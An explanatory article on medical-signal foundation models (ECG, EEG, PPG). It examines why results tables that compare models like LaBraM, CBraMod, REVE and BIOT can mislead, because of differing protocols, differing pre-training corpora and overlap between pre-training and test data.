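# How reliable are published comparisons of AI models for medical signals?

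## Medical signals, pre-trained models and how papers compare them

Medical signals are measurements that a device takes from the body many times a second and records over time. The electrocardiogram (ECG) records the electrical activity of the heart, and the electroencephalogram (EEG) that of the brain. Photoplethysmography (PPG), the optical method smartwatches use to measure pulse, tracks the blood moving under the skin. Over the past few years, researchers have built AI models that learn from large collections of these recordings and can then be used for many different tasks. A paper that introduces such a model usually includes a table in which it scores higher than earlier models. The higher score may not mean the model is better, because the scores in one table are often obtained in quite different ways.

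### What the signals record

A standard hospital ECG uses ten electrodes on the chest and limbs to produce twelve traces, called leads, each showing the heart from a different angle. A recording typically lasts ten seconds. A normal heartbeat produces a familiar sequence of waves, and cardiologists use their shape and spacing to judge rhythm, conduction and signs of damaged muscle. ECG models automate parts of that reading. *Foundation Models in Electrocardiogram* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a review of 46 papers, lists arrhythmia detection alongside more ambitious tasks, such as predicting heart failure and grouping patients by risk.

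EEG is a weaker and messier signal. Its amplitude mostly stays within a tenth of a millivolt, and the skull and scalp blur it before it reaches the electrodes. *BIOT* (Yang, Westover and Sun, 2023) describes a typical sample for seizure detection as 16 channels measured 256 times a second for ten seconds, which gives the model a grid of 16 by 2,560 numbers. A clinical model may have to use such a grid to tell a seizure from other activity, or an abnormal recording from a normal one. In sleep medicine, the model assigns each half-minute of the recording to one of five sleep stages. Researchers who work on brain–computer interfaces use the same signal for other tasks, such as identifying which movement a person is imagining (motor imagery) or which emotion a film clip has aroused.

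A PPG sensor shines light into the skin and measures how much comes back. Blood absorbs light, so less comes back with each pulse. The trace gives the heart rate and, with two colours of light, the oxygen level of the blood. Researchers also train models to detect atrial fibrillation or estimate blood pressure from it. Wearables record huge amounts of PPG, but wrist movement easily distorts it.

A downstream task is a specific problem on which researchers score a model. Researchers can define different tasks on the same dataset. PTB-XL, a public ECG collection, has dozens of diagnostic labels, but Yang and colleagues cut its recordings into five-second pieces and had their model decide only whether an arrhythmia was present. FACED, an EEG emotion dataset, has nine classes in some papers but eight in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026), because the public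 release they used lacked the neutral category.

### How a foundation model learns

Expert labels are slow and expensive to obtain, while hospitals and laboratories hold many thousands of hours of unlabelled recordings. To make use of these, researchers train a foundation model once on a large collection of recordings, called the pre-training corpus, and then adapt it to many tasks. Most of these models are small compared with those behind chatbots. BIOT, by Yang and colleagues, has about 3 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and Han and colleagues count even modest convolutional networks as foundation models.

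Without labels, the training exercise has to be built from the recordings themselves. The most common exercise is filling gaps. El Ouahidi, Lys and colleagues (2025), in *REVE*, cut each EEG channel into short patches, hide some of them and train the model to reconstruct the missing signal from the rest. They hide patches in blocks that span neighbouring electrodes and moments, because neighbouring stretches of EEG are so alike that the model could fill an isolated gap by little more than copying. Jiang, Zhao and Lu (2024), in *Large Brain Model for Learning Generic Representations with Tremendous EEG Data*, found that training failed to converge when their model reconstructed the raw signal directly. So they first built a dictionary of discrete codes that summarise the frequency content of a patch, then trained their model, LaBraM, to predict the codes of hidden patches. Yang and colleagues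 used a contrastive exercise, in which BIOT is given a copy of a recording with channels and segments missing and trained to pick out the intact original from among other recordings.

Hospitals often store an ECG recording with a written report, which provides another source of training data. Builders can train one network on the signals and another on the texts, so that an ECG and its own report have similar representations and mismatched pairs have dissimilar ones. The method comes from CLIP, a model that learned this way from images and their captions.

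*EEG-FM-Compass* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys 55 EEG foundation models, two thirds of them from 2025 or 2026. Six of these models recur in the comparisons that other researchers have rechecked. The sizes below come from the survey, except for the size of CBraMod's corpus. The survey lists the raw total of 27,062 hours, but *CBraMod* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 9,000 hours remained after cleaning.

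| EEG model | Distinguishing idea | Pre-training corpus | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOT (2023) | turns signals of any format, EEG or ECG, into one sequence of short tokens | 58,021 hours, EEG and ECG together | 3.2 million |
| LaBraM (2024) | predicts discrete codes for hidden patches | 2,500 hours | 5.8 to 369 million |
| CBraMod (2024) | reconstructs hidden patches, treating relations across electrodes and across time separately | about 9,000 hours | 4 million |
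| EEGPT (2024) | combines masked prediction with reconstruction | hours not reported | 4.7 and 25 million |
| LUNA (2025) | compresses any electrode layout into a representation of fixed size | 21,928 hours | 7 to 311 million |
| REVE (2025) | encodes the position of each electrode in space, so that layouts can vary | 61,415 hours | 12 to 408 million |

The ECG models that recur differ more in what they learn from:

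- CLOCS learns by contrast, drawing together recordings of one patient from different moments and different leads.
- MERL aligns ECGs with their written reports, and can then classify a condition from a description in words.
- D-BETA also learns from ECGs with reports, and adds gap-filling in both the signal and the text.
- ECGFounder learns from diagnostic labels on a very large hospital archive.
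- ECG-JEPA fills gaps, but predicts an abstract representation of the hidden stretch instead of the voltage curve.

### From checkpoint to score

Pre-training ends with a checkpoint, a saved set of model weights, and outsiders can test only the checkpoints that the builders release. Jiang and colleagues trained LaBraM in three sizes. *MAGE* (2026), which presents a later EEG model, compares that model only with the smallest LaBraM, because no other checkpoint was public. The largest LaBraM scored higher than the smallest on TUAB, a collection from Temple University Hospital in which experts have marked each recording as normal or abnormal. Jiang and colleagues report a balanced accuracy (the mean over classes of the share classified correctly) of 0.826 for the largest version and 0.814 for the smallest.

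A pre-trained checkpoint needs to be adapted with labelled examples before it can stage sleep or name an arrhythmia. There are two main ways to do this. A linear probe freezes the model and trains only a linear classifier on its outputs, which measures how much useful information the representation already holds. Full fine-tuning updates all of the model's weights on the labelled data. Methods such as LoRA, which trains small matrices added inside the model, fall between the two and need fewer resources than full fine-tuning. The choice of method can change scores substantially. On a four-class motor imagery dataset, where guessing would give 0.25, El Ouahidi and colleagues report 0.648 for REVE-Base after fine-tuning and 0.537 when frozen. For LaBraM-Base, the scores are 0.617 and 0.372.

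Adaptation and testing need separate data, so researchers divide the labelled recordings into three parts, a division called the split. The model learns from the training part. Researchers use the validation part to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep. The test part supplies the score and should play no role before then. Yang and colleagues split the 23 patients in the CHB-MIT seizure dataset by number: 1 to 19 for training, 20 and 21 for validation, and 22 and 23 for testing. They then swapped the validation and test patients and averaged the results, so the published score is based on four patients.

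Yang and colleagues assigned patients to the parts of the split before cutting the recordings into samples. If the recordings are cut first, pieces of one person's recording can land in both training and test, and the model can score well by recognising the person. A subject-disjoint split, in which no person appears in more than one part, prevents this. Splitting by trial can still be fair for a brain–computer interface that its owner calibrates before use, since it can learn from that owner's earlier trials. Wang and colleagues divided FACED by subject but SEED-V, another emotion dataset, by trial, so even within one paper, one "emotion recognition" score measures performance on new people and the other on new trials from people seen in training.

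A score also needs a baseline for comparison. The baselines in these papers are usually earlier foundation models and networks trained only on labeled data for a single task. Two baselines that take less compute appear less often. One is a plain classifier on band power, the strength of the EEG in a handful of frequency ranges. The other is an untrained copy of the model, with the same architecture but random weights, which lets researchers measure what pre-training adds.

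The evaluation protocol consists of all the choices made between a checkpoint and its score (preprocessing, split, adaptation, tuning, checkpoint selection and metric). The results table reports the outcome as one number per dataset, often with a ± figure. In the LaBraM paper, that figure is the standard deviation over five runs with different random seeds. It measures how much the score varies between training runs, but doesn't show how the score would change with other patients.

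### Where the numbers in a table come from

A results table lists models down the side and datasets across the top, and often the authors ran only their own model. El Ouahidi and colleagues compare REVE with ten earlier models on nine datasets in their main table and state that they took the earlier models' scores from existing studies. Some of these scores can be traced through earlier papers. BIOT's balanced accuracy on TUAB, 0.7959, appears in the 2024 table of Jiang and colleagues, who took their baselines from Yang and colleagues and chose the best available result for each. The REVE table repeats that score a year later, along with LaBraM-Base's 0.8140 and the scores of five older networks, all unchanged to the fourth decimal. Wang and colleagues reran a competing model only where nobody had yet published a result.

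Copying published scores is defensible because the builders of a model know how to tune it, and a competitor who reruns it has little reason to try as hard. But a copied score is comparable only if the new model goes through the same protocol. El Ouahidi and colleagues kept the earlier data splits but fine-tuned their model differently from the rivals whose scores they copied. They first trained the classifier with the model frozen, then unfroze the model, used LoRA, and blended pairs of training examples (Mixup) to limit overfitting.

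On the sleep dataset ISRUC, even the input differs. El Ouahidi and colleagues found that the earlier code used a chin electrode in place of an EEG electrode. They corrected this for REVE and said so in a note, but left the scores copied from earlier work unchanged. REVE-Base scores 0.7819 and CBraMod 0.7865, but because of the different inputs, these scores can't be used to tell which model stages sleep better. In the average at the end of the table, REVE-Base leads CBraMod by 2.5 points over nine datasets, but more than half of that lead comes from one motor imagery dataset, where the gap is 12.6 points. Over the other eight, the average lead is about 1.3 points.

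Rerunning competing models removes some of these differences but can add new ones. The *MAGE* researchers ran LaBraM themselves, freezing all its encoder layers and tuning only the layer that first turns raw signal into patches, which they said made the comparison with other models fair. Jiang and colleagues had fine-tuned LaBraM for their own results, so the two papers report results from the same checkpoint under different procedures. El Ouahidi and colleagues also reran CBraMod for their linear probes, using its official code and checkpoint, which makes those results easier to interpret than their main table.

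Jeon and colleagues conclude that published scores cannot be compared across papers at all, because splits, classifier heads (the small networks that turn a model's outputs into an answer) and training schedules all differ. The REVE paper suggests a slightly milder conclusion because it held the splits constant, but the fine-tuning alone is enough to leave the cause of a small lead uncertain.

### Shared benchmarks

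One remedy is for a single team to run every model on the same data. Kastrati and colleagues did this in *EEG-Bench* (2025), with three foundation models on 14 datasets. *EEG-FM-Bench* (2026), by Xiong, Li and colleagues, also uses 14 datasets, with seven EEG models and two general time-series models, and systematically varies the adaptation method and the classifier head. They had noticed that EEGPT's developers used a frozen model with a linear probe, REVE's used two-stage fine-tuning, and CBraMod's used classifiers tailored to each dataset. *OmniEEG-Bench* (2026) covers ten models and 54 datasets. EEG-Arena, which Chen, Peng and colleagues introduced in *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (2026), compares the most models, with 30 foundation models and 25 supervised baselines on 57 tasks. For ECG, *BenchECG and xECG* (2025) introduced BenchECG, which has eight public datasets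 and ten tasks.

A shared benchmark still uses only one of several possible protocols. The *OmniEEG-Bench* team found that larger models tend to rank better, while Chen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from size. Benchmark creators also sometimes test their own models. The BenchECG team presented its model, xECG, in the same paper as the benchmark, and xECG had the best average rank under both fine-tuning and linear probing.

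### Models A and B

Suppose a paper introduces an EEG foundation model, A, and compares it with an older one, B. The researchers fine-tuned A themselves and copied B's row of scores from the paper that introduced B. Both models are fictitious, as are the scores, which are balanced accuracies in per cent.

| Model | Sleep staging | Abnormal EEG | Seizure detection | Motor imagery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
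| B | 74 | 80 | 68 | 57 |
| A | 77 | 83 | 71 | 60 |

Model A may beat model B by three points on every dataset without having a better design, though most readers would conclude otherwise. A may have been trained on ten times as many recordings as B, including some from the datasets in the table. B might have gained as much as A from the fine-tuning recipe that only A received. The authors may also have tested a fifth dataset, on which B won, and left it out.

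## What a higher score proves when models learned from different data

A results table with model A above model B invites the conclusion that A's builders found a better way to build a model. That conclusion rests on three premises:

1. A scored higher than B.
2. Nothing but the method differed.
3. The datasets and the metric stand for the intended use.

"Method" here means the architecture and the training objective, which another team could apply to its own recordings. A results table gives direct evidence only about the first premise. Whether the third holds depends on the reader, since a clinic that wants to detect seizures learns little from motor imagery scores. Pre-training puts the second premise in doubt because each team usually assembles its own corpus, and these corpora differ in size, origin and the patients they cover.

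How much a difference in training data matters depends on the claim. A method claim is that an architecture or training objective is better, other things being equal. A system claim is that one finished model performs better than another, whatever the reason. A hospital that wants software to flag abnormal EEGs needs only a system claim. If model A is more accurate because it learned from ten times as many recordings, A is still the model to install. A laboratory planning its own model needs a method claim, because it can copy A's architecture but may not have access to A's recordings.

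A system claim therefore doesn't need premise 2, but it still needs the other two. "Scored higher" must mean higher on the same test, after both models were adapted with equal care. A method claim needs all three premises.

### How much more data can add

Chen and colleagues tested premise 2 directly for EEG. They pre-trained the REVE-Base architecture six times, on 600, 1,500, 3,000, 7,500, 15,000 and 30,000 hours of recordings. REVE-Base had ranked first in one of their two main comparisons. They kept the number of parameters, the training objective and the optimisation algorithm the same, then fine-tuned each checkpoint on their benchmark tasks. Between the smallest corpus and the largest, the average score rose by 6.69 percentage points within subjects (new trials from people seen in training) and by 4.22 points across subjects (new people).

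The gaps between published EEG models are often smaller than that. For example, REVE-Base beat CBraMod by an average of 2.5 points, and REVE had learned from nearly seven times as much EEG data.

The gains that Chen and colleagues measured allow a rough estimate of how much that difference could add to a score. Going from 600 to 30,000 hours takes between five and six doublings. If every doubling adds the same amount, the gains come to about 0.7 points per doubling across subjects and 1.2 within subjects. At those rates, a corpus seven times larger would add between 2 and 3.3 points, and REVE-Base's lead over CBraMod falls in that range. The fictitious model A, which had ten times as many recordings as B, would gain between 2.5 and 3.9 points from data alone, and its lead in the table was 3 points.

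The calculation is crude because it extends a curve for one architecture past its last measured point, and CBraMod's architecture might gain more or less from extra data. It can't show that REVE's design contributes nothing. But a reader who sees only the two scores can't rule out that the data accounts for most of the difference between them.

It is also unclear what raised the scores in the experiment. Chen and colleagues don't list the number of training steps among the settings they held fixed. If each run passed over its corpus equally often, the 30,000-hour model also trained fifty times as long as the 600-hour one. The larger corpora may also have covered more hospitals and devices. These doubts affect what builders should do to get a better model, but premise 2 still fails, because all six runs used the same architecture and objective, so none of the gain is evidence for a better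 method.

The researchers also measured how far fine-tuning moved each model's weights. The more data a checkpoint was pretrained on, the less its weights moved and the more its outputs changed. This suggests that the larger corpora gave fine-tuning a better starting point, which would improve a model's results on many tasks at once and could easily be mistaken for the effect of a better design.

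### Where the recordings come from

In *PRISM*, Lahiri, Runwal and colleagues (2026) trained one architecture, modelled on REVE's, on two corpora that differed in origin. The narrower one combined recordings from Temple University Hospital with a motor imagery dataset from PhysioNet, a public repository of medical signals. The wider one added to these 4,170 hours of EEG from 9,663 people at clinics in South Asia, which used several makes of EEG machine. Both training runs used the same preprocessing and settings.

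They scored both checkpoints on six tasks, first with the model frozen and then after full fine-tuning. They call the frozen test linear probing, although the classifier they train on the model's outputs is a small two-layer network. The table gives the balanced accuracies for five of the tasks.

| Task | Frozen, narrower corpus | Frozen, wider corpus | Fine-tuned, narrower corpus | Fine-tuned, wider corpus |
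|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia (ADFTD) | 0.554 | 0.533 | 0.524 | 0.545 |
| Motor imagery (BCI-IV-2a) | 0.481 | 0.507 | 0.542 | 0.543 |
| Motor imagery (PhysioNet) | 0.604 | 0.593 | 0.631 | 0.640 |
| Sleep staging (HMC) | 0.682 | 0.679 | 0.703 | 0.673 |
| Pathology (Siena) | 0.650 | 0.638 | 0.738 | 0.738 |

On the sixth task, telling mental arithmetic from rest, training on the wider corpus gave a score of 0.649 with the model frozen, compared with 0.576 for the narrower corpus. After fine-tuning, the wider corpus gave equal or higher scores. Across all six tasks, the narrower corpus gave higher scores on four with the model frozen, but only on sleep staging after fine-tuning.

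Lahiri and colleagues attribute the change to where the benchmarks come from. Most public EEG datasets come from the same European and North American sources as the narrower corpus, so a model trained on that corpus already fits them with its weights frozen. The model trained on the wider corpus needs fine-tuning before its more varied training data helps. For sleep staging, they suggest that the stages differ in such coarse features of the signal that a more varied population adds little.

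The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. No gap in the table exceeds three points, and the researchers report one figure per cell, without showing how much results varied across repeated runs. The pre-training data for both checkpoints also included the PhysioNet motor imagery recordings. The paper's largest gap, 12.3 points in favour of the wider corpus, comes from a test of epilepsy diagnosis on only 20 patients.

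Even so, the table shows how premise 2 can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose two teams had each trained one of these checkpoints with the same method and published it under a different name. Readers of the frozen scores would mostly have credited the first team with the better method, and readers of the fine-tuned scores would mostly have credited the second.

### Three corpora against 92

Lahiri and colleagues also argue that the number of pre-training datasets is a confounder in model comparisons, meaning that it varies along with the supposed cause and may itself produce the effect. Builders cite large dataset counts as a reason to expect a good model, but when that model scores higher, nobody can tell whether the count, the architecture or the objective was responsible. Lahiri and colleagues propose that every paper on a new EEG model include an experiment that varies the corpus and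 holds everything else fixed.

That conclusion follows from the three premises, but the paper also concludes, more ambitiously, that well-chosen variety in training data can replace scale. REVE learned from 92 datasets and PRISM from three, yet PRISM did better in three of four comparisons, with margins from −1 to +18 points across the four. These comparisons cover only two motor imagery datasets, each scored under two benchmark protocols. PRISM and REVE also differ in parts of their training other than the data, so the argument about confounding applies to this comparison too.

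The number of datasets, three for PRISM and 92 for REVE, is also a poor guide to how much EEG each model learned from. REVE learned from 61,415 hours. PRISM's total is uncertain because Lahiri and colleagues give the hours only for the South Asian recordings. *OmniEEG-Bench* lists 27,062 hours for the Temple University corpus. If Lahiri and colleagues used all of it, PRISM learned from at least 31,000 hours, about half of REVE's total. If they discarded as much as CBraMod's builders did when they cleaned the same corpus, PRISM learned from about 13,000 hours, or about a fifth. A thirtyfold difference in datasets may therefore be only a twofold to fivefold difference in hours.

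Among other models, the one trained on more datasets can have fewer hours of data. LaBraM was trained on 19 datasets totaling about 2,500 hours, while CBraMod was trained on a single dataset that, even after cleaning, had more than three times as many hours. A paper that reports only the number of datasets or only the hours leaves out much of what a reader needs to judge the comparison.

Six of the seven *PRISM* authors are affiliated with NeuroDx, a company in India. They conclude that clinical recordings from South Asia are highly valuable, so the affiliation is relevant. It is another reason to want an independent team to repeat the experiment with more tasks and several training runs, though it is not evidence against the figures.

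### Why ranking released models cannot settle the cause

Pre-training the same model repeatedly is expensive. Benchmark teams can more easily collect checkpoints that others have released, rank them, and look for features that the high-ranking ones share. Two such analyses from 2026 reached different conclusions about model size.

*OmniEEG-Bench* ranked ten released models by linear probing. For each evaluation dataset, it computed the rank correlation between the models' places and features such as model size. Larger models tended to rank better, as did models pre-trained on more datasets. The median correlation for the number of pre-training datasets was −0.27, where a negative sign means that more datasets went with a better place. Hours of EEG and the number of people recorded correlated more weakly with rank. The paper describes the pattern as scaling-law behaviour, by analogy with the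 regular gains that language models show as they grow.

Chen and colleagues tested 30 models and found no consistent effect of parameter count under either linear probing or fine-tuning. Some of the best evidence comes from comparing different sizes of the same model. REVE-Base, with 69 million parameters, had a higher average score than REVE-Large, with 408 million. The smallest version of ST-EEGFormer, a 2026 model, has 33 million parameters and beat versions with 111 and 328 million on one of the two kinds of electrode arrangement tested.

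Both reports can be accurate because they cover different sets of models and different tests. *OmniEEG-Bench* found the link between size and rank in frozen models. When the same team fine-tuned all the weights, CBraMod and LaBraM had the two best average ranks, though they have only about 5 and 6 million parameters.

The correlations are also weaker evidence than their p-values suggest. For the number of pre-training datasets, *OmniEEG-Bench* reports p = 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ from a test of whether the correlation recurs across test datasets. It does, but every one of those correlations is calculated from the same ten models. If a model pre-trained on many datasets performs well for some other reason, it will push the correlation in the same direction on almost every test dataset. The test therefore can't show that another ten models would produce the same pattern.

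With so few models, the listed size of a single one can affect the conclusion. *OmniEEG-Bench* lists BENDR, a model from 2021, at 4 million parameters, while Chen and colleagues list it at 157 million. BENDR scored exactly at chance on several *OmniEEG-Bench* tasks. With the smaller figure, this result supports the idea that small models do badly, but with the larger one it is a counterexample.

The year of publication had the strongest link with rank of all the numerical features the team examined. The year has no effect of its own but stands in for everything that changed between older and newer models, including their size, data, objectives and the skill of their builders. The other features also stand in for other changes, though less obviously, since newer models tend to be larger and to use more datasets.

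A score depends on all these things together, and each released checkpoint has only one combination of them. Testing the checkpoints on more datasets measures those combinations more precisely but adds no new ones. To find out what the corpus contributes, somebody has to train the same architecture on a different corpus.

Comparing models that differ in several ways can hide the benefit of more training data. Four of the ten models in *OmniEEG-Bench* learned from the Temple University corpus alone, including CBraMod, which came second overall under linear probing, and BENDR. Hours of data can hardly explain the order among these four, so the weak correlation between hours and scores across all ten is no surprise. When Chen and colleagues held the architecture fixed, more hours helped at every step. Because the models they compared by size also differed in other ways, they describe that analysis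 as observational and call for experiments that vary size alone.

### Five training objectives on the same ECGs

A claim that one training method is better than another requires training the competing models on the same data. *Pretraining Strategies and Scaling for ECG Foundation Models* (Al-Masud and Strodthoff, 2026) does this for ECG, pre-training an encoder with 3 million parameters under five objectives. The full corpus held 11 million ECG samples, nearly all from the Harvard-Emory ECG Database. Each run on the full corpus took between 26 and 45 hours on a single graphics processor, so computing time is no great obstacle to a controlled comparison, at least for small models.

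The objectives differ in what the model has to predict:

- CPC (contrastive predictive coding) has the model pick out the true next stretches of a signal from other stretches of the same recording.
- JEPA has it predict an abstract representation of a hidden stretch, as in ECG-JEPA.
- data2vec is similar, but the target is an average over several layers of a slowly updated copy of the model.
- DinoSR and HuBERT++ first sort stretches of signal into clusters, then have the model predict the cluster of a hidden stretch. DinoSR assigns each stretch to one cluster, and HuBERT++ gives it a degree of membership in several.

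After fine-tuning on 26 clinical tasks, CPC came out best. Its median rank was 1 in six of the seven task categories, where rank 1 includes every model not significantly worse than the best. The differences were mostly small. In predicting admission to intensive care, for instance, CPC reached an AUROC of 0.758 and the other four between 0.749 and 0.753. (AUROC is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one.)

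The paper's appendices also give scores for smaller corpora and for two other architectures. The main encoder is built on S4, a state space model, which carries a running summary along the signal. The alternatives are a Transformer and Net1D, a convolutional network. The following table averages the published scores over the eleven tasks that appear in all of these experiments. The scores are macro-AUROC, the unweighted mean of the AUROC over all labels.

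| Objective | S4, 106,000 ECGs | S4, 753,000 ECGs | S4, 11 million ECGs | Transformer, 753,000 ECGs | Net1D, 753,000 ECGs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPC | 0.918 | 0.932 | 0.932 | 0.901 | 0.898 |
| HuBERT++ | 0.920 | 0.929 | 0.929 | 0.877 | 0.893 |
| JEPA | 0.919 | 0.926 | 0.929 | 0.897 | 0.883 |
| DinoSR | 0.915 | 0.925 | – | 0.898 | 0.916 |
| data2vec | 0.908 | 0.913 | – | 0.903 | 0.914 |

Two cells are empty because the published results for the full corpus list identical scores for DinoSR and data2vec, to three decimal places, on all eleven tasks, which is probably a copying error.

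When S4 models are pre-trained on the same 753,000 ECGs, the best and worst objectives are 1.8 points apart. Differences in pre-training data can't explain that gap, so it supports a claim about the method in a way that a comparison of released checkpoints could not. But increasing the corpus from 106,000 to 753,000 ECGs also adds between 0.6 and 1.3 points, depending on the objective, and moves CPC from third place to first.

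Comparing models trained on different data can easily exaggerate the difference between them. If one team had published results for CPC trained on 753,000 ECGs and another for HuBERT++ trained on 106,000, CPC would have appeared more than a point better. When both are trained on the same 753,000 ECGs, CPC leads by about a quarter of a point.

Average scores barely improve when the corpus grows fifteenfold from 753,000 ECGs. CPC gains almost nothing, HuBERT++ gains nothing and JEPA gains about 0.3 points. Al-Masud and Strodthoff conclude that, for most objectives, more data keeps bringing meaningful improvements up to 11 million samples. Pre-training error does keep falling, most regularly for CPC and JEPA, but scores on these eleven tasks improve little. A tenfold difference between two ECG corpora may therefore matter a good deal if both are small and hardly at all if both are large.

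The source of the recordings mattered less than their number. In a separate experiment, Al-Masud and Strodthoff replaced the 753,000 ECGs with a similar number from another hospital archive, MIMIC-IV-ECG. The average score across the eleven tasks rose for all five objectives, by only 0.1 to 0.7 points. Changes on single tasks could be larger, such as JEPA's 3-point gain on children's ECGs.

The last two columns of the table show that the ranking of objectives depends on the encoder. Data2vec is clearly the worst of the five objectives with S4, but it is the best with the Transformer and a close second to DinoSR with Net1D, well ahead of CPC. The finding that CPC is the best objective therefore holds for the S4 encoder, and a team that uses Transformers has no reason to expect the same order.

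The study supports the choice of S4 more strongly. On average, S4 beats the Transformer under every objective, and Net1D under all but data2vec, where the two tie. For CPC, the choice of architecture changes the score by more than 3 points. However, the conditions were not quite equal, because Al-Masud and Strodthoff tested different learning rates on S4 and used the one that suited it for all three architectures, which also differ in size.

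Training the models on the same corpus removes one large confounder, but differences in tuning remain. CPC had an advantage because it is close to a model that the same research group had published earlier, so the researchers knew how to train it. They also acknowledge that they tuned data2vec less thoroughly than some of its competitors. The encoder differs too, since CPC uses a version that reads the signal in only one direction, unlike the other four models.

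### Data as part of the product

Builders can reply that data is a legitimate part of a product. Collecting, cleaning and licensing recordings is a large share of the work, and it benefits the people who use the finished model. A hospital has no reason to prefer a less accurate model just because its builders had less data.

This reply is a good defence of a system claim, but it doesn't support a method claim. A laboratory that already owns a large archive of EEG has no reason yet to prefer model A's architecture to B's, since B's might do just as well with the same recordings. The reply also doesn't support a claim about the data itself, such as that a more varied corpus gives better models. Testing that claim requires an experiment like those in *PRISM* and EEG-Arena, which hold the architecture fixed and change the corpus.

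A stronger version of the reply is that some methods are better because they can use more data. REVE can learn from recordings with many different electrode layouts, while a model that needs a fixed set of channels has to leave out some of those recordings. Training both on a small corpus with one standard layout would remove the advantage REVE was designed to have. The same problem arises in ECG, where MERL needs written reports and ECGFounder needs diagnostic labels, so neither could learn from signals alone.

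This is a fair objection to making every model learn from identical recordings, but premise 2 does not require that. Researchers could give all methods access to the same pool of recordings and let each use whatever part its design allows. If REVE then learned from more recordings than its competitor, that difference in data would be due to its method. In the published comparisons, the difference may only reflect which recordings each team could collect.

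## When the test data was already in the pre-training data

Extra pre-training recordings are a fair advantage if they make a model better for future patients. Recordings from the test set may not do that. A model can score well on them because it was trained on them, but future patients' recordings will not be in the pre-training data. The test then no longer represents the intended use, as the third premise requires, so even a system claim becomes doubtful.

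Corpus overlap occurs when a model's pre-training corpus includes a dataset used to test it. It often affects only one model on one dataset, so it doesn't cancel out when a reader compares two rows of a results table.

### Degrees of overlap

Leakage means that the model received information about the test itself beforehand. Pre-training data can be similar to the test data without causing leakage.

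| What the model learned from | What it could carry into the test | Leakage? |
|---|---|---|
| The test recordings with their labels | The answers | Yes |
| The test recordings without labels | Familiarity with these exact signals | Yes, though probably weaker |
| Other recordings of the test patients | Features peculiar to each person | Yes, if the score is meant to hold for new people |
| A different dataset of the same kind | Familiarity with the equipment, the patients and the type of task | No |

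Whether a test is fair depends on which part of the dataset was used in pre-training. A checkpoint pre-trained only on the training split can still be tested fairly on the rest, because fine-tuning uses the training split anyway.

Testing a model on recordings it saw without labels during pre-training is reasonable if the goal is to measure how well a hospital could label its own archive with a model pre-trained on that archive. But most readers take a published score as a forecast for patients who arrive later.

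The last row of the table is the least controversial. In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) say it is debatable whether such familiarity counts as leakage, since the purpose of pre-training is to learn the domain.

### Two documented cases

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) introduce a model for long EEG recordings in *NeurDuo-EEG*. They also check the pre-training data of seven models, including their own, against their five test datasets. In two of the 35 pairs of model and test dataset, the pre-training data overlaps with the test dataset. In another nine, the model was pre-trained on a different dataset of the same kind.

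The first case is LaBraM on KaggleERN, a dataset from a 2014 competition. The task is to tell from the EEG whether a spelling device has just picked the wrong item. LaBraM's list of 16 pre-training datasets includes the "Inria BCI Challenge", the same dataset under another name. The organisers released the EEG of all 26 participants, so LaBraM's pre-training data most likely included the signals of the ten test participants, though without labels.

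The second case is more serious. BIOT's developers trained one of their released checkpoints on several datasets, including the training part of the CHB-MIT seizure dataset with its seizure labels. That part covers 20 of the dataset's 24 folders. Wang, Li and colleagues tested on all 24 in turn, so 88.6% of their test segments came from folders that BIOT had already been trained on. Testing only on the other four folders would avoid most of the problem, but one of them, chb21, contains later recordings of the patient in chb01, which is among the 20.

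The table shows the models' scores on the two datasets after full fine-tuning. CHB-MIT scores are AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, where guessing would score about 0.005.

| Model | KaggleERN (AUROC) | CHB-MIT, 15 channels (AUPRC) | CHB-MIT, 2 channels (AUPRC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOT | 0.496 | 0.208 (overlap) | 0.124 (overlap) |
| CBraMod | 0.571 | 0.163 | 0.277 |
| LaBraM | 0.546 (overlap) | 0.154 | 0.056 |
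| EEGPT | 0.600 | 0.180 | 0.183 |
| ST-EEGFormer | 0.514 | 0.034 | 0.033 |
| REVE-Base | 0.604 | 0.163 | 0.131 |
| Best method without pre-training | 0.623 | 0.285 | 0.224 |
| NeurDuo, smallest version | 0.636 | 0.413 | 0.370 |

Neither model won the task on which it had an unfair advantage. The overlap may still have helped, since nobody knows what the same models would have scored without it. BIOT's results look suspicious because it came last or second to last among the six older foundation models on the first metric reported for the other four datasets, but first among them on CHB-MIT with 15 channels. LaBraM, which was pre-trained without labels, came only fourth on KaggleERN.

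This fits the idea that labelled overlap helps more, but BIOT also learned mostly from clinical recordings, which may suit seizure detection. Its lead over EEGPT is small compared with the variation between test folds, so it could be chance, and BIOT fell to fourth with two channels.

### Temple University Hospital

Overlap is harder to establish for recordings from Temple University Hospital (TUH), which are used throughout EEG research. The full collection is called TUEG. Researchers have labelled subsets of it for particular tasks, including TUAB for abnormal EEGs, TUEV for brief events and TUSZ for seizures. They can therefore train a model on TUH data under one name and test it on TUH data under another.

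The BIOT checkpoint was pre-trained on the training splits of TUAB and TUEV. A later test on TUAB can be fair if it keeps the original split, but a new split will put some of BIOT's training data in the test set. CBraMod was pre-trained on TUEG, so it has seen the TUAB test recordings unless its developers removed them first. Readers can't tell whether they did from a dataset list that just says "TUEG". This uncertainty affects widely read comparisons, because the LaBraM and REVE papers both report results on TUAB.

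About 40% of NeurDuo's pre-training hours come from three TUH datasets, TUSZ, TUEP and TUAR. Wang, Li and colleagues avoided overlap with their test data by not testing on TUH data. If another team tests NeurDuo on TUAB, which is also a TUH dataset, some of the test patients could be in the pre-training data, and comparing dataset names won't reveal it.

Dataset names are also unreliable in forecasting. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced the datasets used for 22 models that forecast series such as traffic or electricity demand. One electricity dataset appeared under three names, and two collections used the same name for different data. They conclude that auditors have to compare the data itself, which may also have been rescaled or resampled.

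### What to do with an affected score

Benchmark teams have chosen four policies on overlap between pre-training and test data. The strictest, used in *BenchECG and xECG*, forbids entering a model that has learned from any of the evaluation datasets. Every score then measures performance on datasets new to the model, provided that builders report their training data accurately.

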